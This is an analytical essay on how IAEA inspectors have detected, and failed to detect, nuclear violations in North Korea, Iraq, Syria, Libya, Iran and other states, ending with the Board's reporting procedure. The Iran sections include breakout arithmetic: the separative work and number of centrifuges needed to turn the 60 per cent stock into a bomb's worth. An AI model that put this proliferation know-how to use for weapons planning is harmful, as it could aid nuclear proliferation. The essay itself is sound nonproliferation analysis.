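The share of plutonium-241 that has decayed into americium-241 is 4.7 per cent one year after separation, 9.2 per cent after two and 13.5 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the samples should have given the same age. Analysts instead found at least three ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere.

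The samples proved that the declaration was false, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Older waste might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two places where North Korea seemed to have stored such waste, and one of them was now covered with fresh earth and newly planted trees. North Korea said both were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work.

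In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, demanded a special inspection of both places. A comprehensive agreement allows this when the Agency decides that routine visits and the state's own information are not enough for it to do its job. The extra access normally requires the state's consent, but if the Board declares it essential and urgent, the state must grant it without delay. The Board backed Blix after American officials showed it the images in a closed meeting. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

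Within a year of their first visit to North Korea, inspectors had exposed its declaration as false, mainly through their own samples. This is probably the Agency's best detective work. But they never got into the waste sites, so they never established how much plutonium North Korea had. American intelligence later estimated that it had enough for one or two bombs.

The Agency has made formal use of special inspections in only one other country, Romania, whose government had invited the inspectors in.

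Inspectors did not find North Korea's other route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. The United States accused the country in 2002 of secretly working on it. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building at Yongbyon that the Agency's inspectors had been monitoring until North Korea expelled them 19 months earlier.

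### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In Iraq, inspectors spent most of the 1990s destroying what they had found. They demolished more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment, and removed all the known weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. The IAEA (1997) reported that, from 1996, joint Agency and UN teams made more than 40 visits to sites capable of supporting a weapons programme and found nothing prohibited. By 1998 the Agency saw no sign that Iraq could still produce bomb material in useful amounts. It warned that finding "no indication" of forbidden work did not prove its "non-existence", and thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components.

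The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. When they returned in November 2002, the US government was claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Its main evidence included a purchase of aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and an attempt to buy uranium in Niger.

Iraq said the tubes were for artillery rockets. Inspectors questioned the engineers, went through design and purchase records, and compared the tubes with rockets Iraq had already built, finding that the dimensions matched. They concluded that Iraq would have had great difficulty turning such tubes into working centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy held the same view.

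The Niger claim fell apart faster. The Agency asked for the evidence in December 2002 and received copies of the documents in February. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited the wrong constitution. Inspectors found some of the mistakes with an ordinary internet search. (Britain maintained that it had separate evidence of an Iraqi approach to Niger.)

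On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the Agency, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic". After 218 inspections at 141 sites, he had found no evidence of a revived programme. He asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

American investigators then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The Agency could not make the same search, although a spokeswoman told RFE/RL that its inspectors were ready to go back. Its 1998 warning also proved correct when, in June 2003, an Iraqi scientist dug up centrifuge parts and drawings he had buried in his garden twelve years before. Inspectors had missed the buried parts, but their overall judgement of Iraq was more accurate than the US government's.

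IAEA inspectors had advantages in Iraq that they have had almost nowhere else. They could enter any building without notice, and they knew the nuclear programme well because they had dismantled it themselves. Their success there shows what inspectors can do with that much access.

### Syria's reactor

Commercial satellites had been photographing a large square building near the Euphrates, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, since 2001. Syria had apparently added walls and roof sections to hide the building's shape. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) records that the Agency received the allegation that the building had been a reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the bombing.

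Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008, and said the building had been a military installation for missiles. Samples from the visit contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria attributed the uranium to Israel's bombs. The Agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' form and location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

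Syria had more difficulty explaining the water pipes. It said the pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km to the east, but satellite images showed that the pumps had no connection to that plant before the bombing. The pipes ran to the destroyed building and back to the river, and the pumps could move enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria connected the pumps to the treatment plant after the bombing. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria in non-compliance.

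A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At 25 megawatts and 300 days a year, it would have made nearly 7 kg a year, close to one significant quantity. It would also have needed about 50 tonnes of uranium fuel to start. The Agency did not know where that fuel was, and Syria refused inspectors access to three other sites that seemed connected to the reactor. No Director General asked for a special inspection. Syria would probably have refused, and much of the evidence was gone, but the Agency left its strongest legal power unused in a case that seemed well suited to it.

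The investigation stalled until 2024, when inspectors were able to take samples at the three places. At one of them, they found many particles of processed uranium, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised full access in June 2025. It reported the hidden uranium in a letter of 17 July 2026, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026).

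According to the Agency's September report, 55 of the 73 tonnes were in fuel rods. The rest was scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The store held about 520 kg of U-235, or seven significant quantities. Syria had made the fuel itself, in a plant it had also kept secret. The Agency declared its questions resolved (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*), and the Board ended the case on 9 September.

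Murphy reported for Reuters on 1 September that the Agency had confirmed the reactor, but Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, from 9 September, said only that it was "very likely". A full load of fuel leaves little doubt that the site was a reactor. Its purpose is less certain. Grossi called its design "very efficient" at making material for weapons but added that "intentions cannot be judged", according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Robert Kelley, a former director of inspections at the Agency, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria. He suggested in Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. Inspectors also visited a site where Syria had planned to reprocess fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.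 nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026). That suggests Syria meant to separate the plutonium itself, but it does not show who would have used it.

Inspectors did make one discovery in Syria on their own. In 2008 and 2009 they found particles of undeclared uranium at a small, declared research reactor that they visited routinely. Syria offered two explanations, but further samples supported neither. It then admitted that its scientists had prepared tens of grams of a uranium compound there, using ore concentrate from a plant in Homs. The Agency and the UN's development programme had supported that plant, which purified phosphoric acid. At the time, Syria also had 73 tonnes of uranium metal somewhere inspectors had never visited.

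### Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt

Romania's case came to light because the government changed, and the new government had good reason to blame its predecessor. In 1992 it told the Agency that scientists under Nicolae Ceaușescu had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, at a research institute in Pitești in 1985.

Libya had a much larger programme and came much closer to keeping it secret. It bought centrifuges, uranium and drawings of a bomb from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped build Pakistan's enrichment plants. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship stopped on its way to Libya with thousands of centrifuge parts. Libyan officials were already in secret talks with both governments, in which the Agency had no part, and Libya renounced its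 weapons programmes in December. Inspectors then checked Libya's account and helped to trace its suppliers, and in doing so learned much about what Iran had bought from the same people. They also learned that Libya had extracted tiny amounts of plutonium in the 1980s at Tajoura, a research centre under safeguards.

The Additional Protocol worked as intended in South Korea, which brought it into force in February 2004 and then had to report much more about its research. That August, South Korea disclosed that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. In the late 1990s, inspectors had found traces of plutonium at a former reactor site in Seoul, and South Korea now admitted to an experiment there in 1982. It said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in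 non-compliance.

Agency analysts learned of uranium work that Egypt had never reported by reading papers its own scientists had published, and asked Egypt about it in 2004. Egypt said it had understood differently what it had to declare. Inspectors found no weapons programme, and again the Board made no finding of non-compliance.

### Declared sites and secret ones

Inspectors themselves were the first to raise concerns about plutonium in North Korea and South Korea, experiments in Egypt, and Syria's research reactor. In each case, they were already visiting the site or knew the organisation that employed the scientists. All but the North Korean case involved very small amounts of nuclear material.

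The Agency's record on large secret plants is far worse. Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria all built or bought major facilities and hid them from the Agency, as North Korea later did with its centrifuges. In every case, someone else knew before the Agency did. Afina and Lewis name Iraq as the exception to the Agency's success, but there are at least four exceptions among countries that were under comprehensive safeguards at the time. These cases also count against Belfield's praise for the Agency's monitoring of violations.

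None of the eight countries is known to have secretly removed a bomb's worth of declared material while inspectors were making regular visits, though Iraq came close with its crash programme. Governments may have held back because they knew inspectors would probably notice. Building in secret may also have been the better option anyway, since a state that diverts declared fuel has limited time before it is discovered. Some diversion may also have gone unnoticed, particularly at the big plutonium plants where measurement errors exceed a bomb's worth. But most of those plants are in countries that already have weapons or show no sign of wanting them.

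After 1991 the Agency began to swipe surfaces for particles, buy satellite images, collect published papers and accept intelligence from governments. It also trained inspectors to ask about things the state had not declared. These changes explain most of the discoveries it made itself. Without samples, inspectors would have had to accept North Korea's declaration, and before the 1990s nobody at the Agency was systematically reading Egyptian chemistry papers.

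The changes did not give the Agency a way to find a hidden plant in a country that would not let inspectors look around. Libya, Iran and Syria all kept nuclear activities secret for at least a decade after the discoveries in Iraq, or began new secret ones in that time. None had an Additional Protocol in force, so the Agency never had the chance to use it against these programmes. No country with a protocol in force has turned out to be running a large secret weapons programme. However, a government with such a programme has good reason not to sign, so this may mostly reflect which countries accept the protocol.

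Undetected violations are a harder problem because nobody can count them. If inspectors and intelligence services together found every serious case, then the system worked, though often late, and the Agency was first to detect only a minority of cases. If there were another eight cases, the system missed half, but the known record would look the same.

The number of violations that went undetected is hard to estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Comparing the violations found by inspectors with those found by intelligence services would work the same way only if the two sets of findings were independent, and inspectors often find things because an intelligence service told them where to look. Eight cases would also be too few. Romania, Libya and Syria later revealed things that inspectors had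 not found, because a government fell or changed its policy. Other governments that stayed in power may have kept similar secrets.

### Depending on governments' intelligence

The Agency has no spies or satellites of its own, so it depends on governments for much of what it knows about hidden work. An overview of the state-level method by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), an American think tank, lists intelligence among the sources in the Agency's file on each country. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing risky for both governments and the Agency but critical to verification.

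A government that shares information about a violation risks exposing how it got it. If an inspector asks about a particular room, the host country may work out who talked. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this fear often stops states from revealing violations they would like to expose. An international body that can keep a secret can help, because it can check the tip and act on it without publishing the source. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments gave the Agency, and found that states shared more after it improved its protection of secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell.

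The explanation makes sense, and the increase in sharing fits it well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better secrecy. The Agency tightened its procedures in the same years that the Cold War ended, Iraq lost a war and inspectors gained new techniques, and any of these could have reduced the number of secret plants. Carnegie and Carson also recognise that the arrangement gives the governments that supply intelligence a quiet influence over the Agency and makes its work less open.

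Better protection of intelligence would not have helped in Syria. Governments share intelligence when doing so serves their own policy, and sometimes bombing serves that policy better. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, and a question from the IAEA would have warned the Syrian government. In its 2011 report, the IAEA regretted that it had not been told sooner and that force was used before it could establish the facts.

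Shared information can also be false. The US government passed the Niger papers to the Agency as evidence, but they were forgeries. The tubes were real, but American officials had misinterpreted them. Details can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to mislead. According to Davenport, American officials reportedly described Syria's newly found material as uranium oxide in August 2026. Inspectors found uranium metal, much of it in finished fuel rods.

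Governments can also introduce a subtler bias by choosing what to leave out. The countries with the best intelligence services have more reason to report on their rivals than on their friends, so the Agency could get a slanted picture even if every tip were true. Russia and others had this in mind when they criticized the state-level method in 2012. They could also point to Iraq in the 1990s, where American intelligence used the UN commission searching for chemical and biological weapons as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi leadership. Once that became public, any government that wanted to keep inspectors out could accuse them of spying.

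The Agency protects itself by checking what it receives against its own evidence. In the Syrian case, two governments supplied pictures of the bombed building. The Agency bought a separate radar image, measured the building on commercial photographs, and calculated how much water the pumps could move. In the Iraqi case, it compared the Niger letters with public facts about Niger. Such checks work well when there is a building to measure or dust to collect, but much less well on documents about bomb design, which a few people can write in an ordinary office and a skilled forger can imitate.

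## What does the case of Iran show?

Few cases show as clearly as Iran's how much of the IAEA's knowledge depends on a state's consent. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, but over the past 24 years inspectors' access has ranged from daily visits to almost none. Their evidence has come from buildings, dust samples and disputed documents.

### An exile group names two sites

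In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The group thought Natanz was a fuel factory, but that December analysts at an American research institute worked out from satellite photographs that it was an enrichment plant. Arak was to make heavy water for a reactor that could produce plutonium. American intelligence was reportedly already watching Natanz, and many specialists suspect that a government gave the exiles their information.

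In September 2002 the Agency asked to visit Natanz, but Iran put off the visit until February 2003. ElBaradei then found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Building these facilities was not clearly a breach, because Iran still followed the old rule, under which a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Iran said none had arrived. Iran accepted the stricter rule that February.

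Iran had more trouble explaining how it knew that the centrifuges worked. Officials said their engineers had relied on published papers, computer models and tests with inert gas. The Agency's experts doubted that anyone would build centrifuges on such a scale without testing them with uranium first. Iran had also bought cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas, from China in 1991 and never declared them. Inspectors had noticed that 1.9 kg of the compound was missing from the cylinders, which Iran blamed on leaky valves.

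The IAEA came to suspect a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran did not let inspectors take samples there until August 2003, after it had refitted the building. The swabs still picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges in the workshop between 1999 and 2002. By November, ElBaradei had reported 18 years of secret work on centrifuges, 12 years on lasers, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium.

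Iran said the highly enriched particles had come into the country on second-hand parts. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts originated, let the Agency examine some components for comparison, and most of the particles matched. This largely confirmed Iran's second account, after swabs had disproved its first.

For 18 years the Agency failed to detect Iran's undeclared nuclear work, because inspectors made routine visits to declared sites and nobody at the Agency knew to look elsewhere. Once inspectors could look elsewhere, they reconstructed most of the enrichment work in nine months. They still missed the most serious part, which was work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some of it was going on in Tehran while they were swabbing the workshop. ElBaradei wrote in November 2003 that he had so far seen "no evidence" of a link to weapons. In 2015 the Agency concluded, partly from documents that governments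 had supplied, that Iran had run a coordinated effort on such work until the end of 2003.

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. In 2007 it went back to the 180-day rule, although the Agency holds that a state cannot make that change alone. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the Agency about it a few days earlier, apparently after realising that the three countries knew. Once again, foreign intelligence services had found a plant before inspectors did.

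### Counting centrifuges

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. It capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched uranium at about 200 kg. It allowed Iran to enrich with about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz and barred enrichment at Fordow. The negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

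Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol again, along with monitoring that no other country has had to accept:

| What inspectors could monitor | Planned duration |
|---|---|
| All uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought | 25 years |
| Manufacture and stocks of the main centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Natanz, with daily access on request | 15 years |

The first two measures made it harder to supply a secret enrichment plant, which needs both uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors track both from the start, a state with a secret plant also needs a secret source of uranium and a secret workshop to make centrifuges, and it could be caught at any of the three.

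The deal limited disputes over access to suspicious sites elsewhere to 24 days. Critics said that Iran could clean up a building in that time. The Kalaye samples suggest that uranium is very hard to remove, even over months, but a laboratory that tests detonators or runs computer models may never have held any. The monitoring was cheap for what it provided. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this work and the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year, about 6 per cent of what it now spends on safeguards.

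The Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover missiles. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. In December 2020, shortly after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions relief came. The government ended it on 23 February 2021.

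For a while, Iran let the Agency's cameras run but kept the recordings. Crisis Group quotes Grossi's warning to the Board that September that the lack of access to this equipment was "seriously compromising" continuity of knowledge. Iran removed the cameras in June 2022. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, confirms that since February 2021 inspectors have not entered the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. The Agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

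This loss had a political cause. The United States left a deal that the Agency said Iran was keeping, and Iran then withdrew most of the access it had granted under it. Inspectors were left with no right to count centrifuge parts, because Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement had never given them one.

### Uranium at 60 per cent

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under the comprehensive agreement. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. According to the IAEA, no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has done this. But a comprehensive agreement sets no upper limit on enrichment, so enriching to 60 per cent did not breach Iran's agreement as long as Iran declared the work and let inspectors measure the product.

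Inspectors noticed fairly small departures from what Iran had declared. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the Agency. Swabs from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent U-235. Iran said that the enrichment level had briefly risen by accident, and the Agency found no sign that Iran was collecting material at that level. Later that year Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors in the core team, using its right to reject individual inspectors.

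Between February and May 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 275 kg to about 409 kg, an increase of nearly one significant quantity a month. Detection worked in this case, as governments received the figures every three months and it was up to them to decide what to do.

### Places that Iran never declared

Inspectors were also investigating Iran's past nuclear work. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of documents about Iran's old weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The Agency used such documents and its own analysis to identify four places where Iran might have used or stored undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. They had nothing to sample at the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had razed the site years before.

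On 31 May 2025, Grossi concluded that all the sites except Turquzabad had belonged to a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had then kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018. At Lavisan-Shian, scientists had used undeclared uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources of a kind that can start the chain reaction in a bomb. Grossi also wrote that he had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

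Iran denies that it had any undeclared material or activities at these places. It calls the documents forgeries and has suggested that saboteurs planted the uranium. Forged papers could not explain the uranium particles, and sabotage at three sites seems unlikely. Still, the Agency found most of this about 16 years after the work ended, and it needed stolen files to do so. It also has not established what happened to all the material, because Iran has not given it credible explanations.

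On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate on these questions since 2019 was non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the Agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it.

### Two wars

The visit to Isfahan was due on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, so the Agency cancelled the visit and stopped inspections. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. By the end of the month the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

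Inspectors returned in late August to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. As a first step, Iran was to report on the condition of those sites and the nuclear material in them, but it never did. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the stockpile, and Iran terminated the Cairo arrangement the same day.

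Even so, inspections continued at the facilities that the attacks had spared. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the June attacks hit eight and left 13 untouched, and the IAEA could not establish the condition of the other, the new Isfahan plant. According to the IAEA, inspectors had visited all but one of the 13 by 27 February 2026, and the exception was a construction site with no nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that they have inspected only Bushehr "since last June".

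The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Two days earlier, Grossi had attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, and technical discussions were due to follow within days. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The Agency stopped inspections for a second time.

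Since then, inspectors have returned only to Bushehr. They went there in June, September and October, according to a condensed Persian text of the Agency's 13 November report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. Iran has not readmitted them to the Tehran research reactor or a nearby laboratory, both of which they had visited in late 2025.

For three weeks in the summer, a fuller return looked possible. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting Iran's highly enriched uranium inside the country under the Agency's supervision. A week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum dead.

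### The missing stockpile

The IAEA estimates that Iran had the following amounts of uranium in the form of hexafluoride when the first attacks began on 13 June 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the others and are maximums, because each enrichment level is a maximum ("up to 60 per cent").

| Enrichment | Uranium | U-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
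| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg themselves, and the Agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Inspectors have not verified any of it since. By mid-November 2026, more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium had gone unchecked for 17 months, whereas the Agency's goal is one month.

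The material in the top row would be easy to hide. As uranium hexafluoride, it weighs about 650 kg and, when solid, takes up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, though Iran has to spread it over many small cylinders to prevent an accidental chain reaction. It is also close to weapons grade. Starting from a thousand atoms of natural uranium, an ideal plant has to remove about 988 atoms of U-238 to reach 60 per cent, and only four more to reach 90 per cent.

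Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of U-235 at 90 per cent takes more than 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 60 from Iran's 60 per cent stock if the plant discards its waste at 20 per cent. If an advanced centrifuge does five units a year, a hidden plant with 170 of them could enrich enough of that stock for one bomb in under a month. The Agency lost count of Iran's centrifuges in 2021 and has been unable to check the uranium since 2025, so it cannot rule out such a plant.

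Nobody has shown that Iran still has a working enrichment plant. The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, and Iranian officials have said that enrichment stopped as a result. The main unknown is the new plant at Isfahan. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats think it may be in a network of tunnels there, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

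Much of the 60 per cent uranium may be in the same tunnels. Iran stored some there before the attacks, and in March 2026 Grossi said the Agency believed a significant amount was still there. In June he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But in February the Agency's analysts had seen vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance, and could not tell from satellite images what the vehicles carried. On 18 November Grossi told reporters he could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026).

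### No finding of diversion

In its report of 13 November, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the Agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors can no longer give the assurance about Iran's declared material that they give for most other countries, although they have not found that Iran diverted any.

The Agency's evidence fits several possibilities. The cylinders of uranium could be behind blocked tunnel entrances. Iran could have moved them to protect them from bombs, with no plan to use them in a weapon. Or its engineers could be turning the uranium into metal in a workshop that nobody has found.

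Refusing inspectors access is normally a reason for suspicion, because a state that has diverted nothing loses little by letting them in. Iran's refusal is weaker evidence since the attacks, because even if Iran has kept all the uranium for peaceful use, the United States or Israel might bomb the site if Iran revealed it. The Agency is right to call its lack of information a serious proliferation concern, but the refusal alone does little to show whether Iran is building a bomb.

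### Iran's argument and the Agency's reply

Iran says the attacks, not its own choices, ended normal inspections. In February 2026 it told the Agency that the attacks had made safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. In November it added that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president kept threatening its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption means blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

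Iranian officials also object that the Agency has not condemned the attacks. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency had no grounds to demand access to bombed sites until it condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes*. He said Iran had built plants underground to protect them from attack, and denied that it was hiding its activities.

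Iran also fears that inspection helps its enemies choose targets. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and Iran suggested that the reward could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The newspaper also notes that military action has twice followed the Agency's findings. In June 2025 Israel attacked one day after the Board's decision. Such a campaign takes more than a day to plan, so the decision can hardly have caused it, but Iranian officials understandably connect the two.

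For all this, Iran has stayed in the NPT. It promises to resume full safeguards once "legal and actual conditions" permit.

Grossi replies that the safeguards agreement is still in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances or make its cooperation depend on an end to threats. He has offered to adapt procedures to Iran's security concerns, and in October he suggested going back to the Cairo arrangement. On the first day of the June 2025 attacks, he reminded the Board that General Conference resolutions treat any armed attack on peaceful nuclear plants as a violation of international law, and said that such plants must never be attacked. Iran wants him to go further and condemn the United States and Israel for breaking this rule.

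The Agency has the better legal case. Iran made its safeguards agreement with the Agency, and neither attacker is a party to it. The agreement lasts as long as Iran remains in the NPT. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Iran has not given notice, and Grossi has said that leaving would be unwise.

Iran's practical objections are strongest for the bombed sites. Collapsed halls and unexploded bombs are dangerous, and the people who drafted the safeguards rules did not plan for them. However, Iran could report on its uranium without letting anyone in, and the Agency has offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design in an office in Tehran. Danger also does not explain which sites Iran opens. It admits inspectors to Bushehr, where the attacks this spring damaged a structure near the reactor, but not to the Tehran research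 reactor, which the 2025 attacks left untouched.

The fear of giving away targets is harder to answer. Even a written report would have to include the uranium's location. Grossi promised in a letter on 12 November to protect Iran's confidential information. The next day, at least three international news agencies covered the Agency's confidential report. That report contained no secret coordinates, but Iran can reasonably doubt that a more sensitive document would stay secret.

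### Who lost track of the uranium?

Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily and had verified 98 per cent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The attacks broke the Agency's continuity of knowledge, and Iran has since prevented its recovery by refusing reports and visits. Better instruments would not have prevented this. Iran could have restored part of that knowledge at modest risk, as it showed by letting inspectors into a dozen undamaged facilities between the two wars.

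Defenders of the attacks argue that inspectors only counted the material while Iran added almost one bomb's worth a month. The bombing stopped known production. But the uranium that would matter most for a bomb probably survived the June strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and governments now know much less about it. Whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely depends partly on what Iran's leaders intend, which inspectors cannot measure.

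Inspectors do not look likely to return soon. On 1 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the February attack a "clear miscalculation" and said the deadlock would probably last a long time, according to The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026). He suggested that Iran, which has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to normal shipping, might keep limited enrichment in exchange for guarantees of free navigation.

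If inspectors return, they could settle much of the question about the stockpile fairly quickly. Uranium in cylinders is easy to weigh and sample, and the Agency can compare the results with its own earlier measurements. But some cylinders may have burst or be out of reach under rubble, and even a tenth of the 60 per cent uranium, if missing, would be enough for a bomb. The centrifuges would be harder to account for, because inspectors have no count of those Iran has built since February 2021 and would have to start from Iran's own records.

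## What happens once a violation is found?

On 9 September 2026 the Board of Governors closed its 15-year-old case against Syria and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Article XII.C of the Statute sets out the procedure for such cases in a few sentences, but governments have bargained over almost every step.

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

The safeguards department settles most discrepancies itself. If a cylinder weighs less than its recorded weight, inspectors ask the operator why, and the cause is usually a clerical mistake or a faulty scale. If the explanation is inadequate, the Agency writes to the government to ask for records, samples or a visit. The Director General normally takes a problem to the Board only after these steps have failed, and years can pass before then.

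Under Article XII.C, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, inspectors report a finding to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board then "shall report the non-compliance" to the Security Council, among others. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* points out that the article uses "shall" rather than "may", but concedes that a report may add little when the Council already knows about the case.

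Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it may also report a state without showing that the state broke any rule. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The model agreement lets states take other disputes to arbitration, but not these findings. The Board's June 2026 resolution on Iran used the language of both grounds for reporting. It repeated that Iran was in non-compliance over old undeclared sites and added that the Agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

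Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that no case up to then had followed the procedure in the Statute and the safeguards agreements. In Iraq's case in 1991, the Security Council ordered inspections before the Board found non-compliance. In Iran's case, the Board took four months to report non-compliance after finding it in 2005–06, and 15 months in 2025–26.

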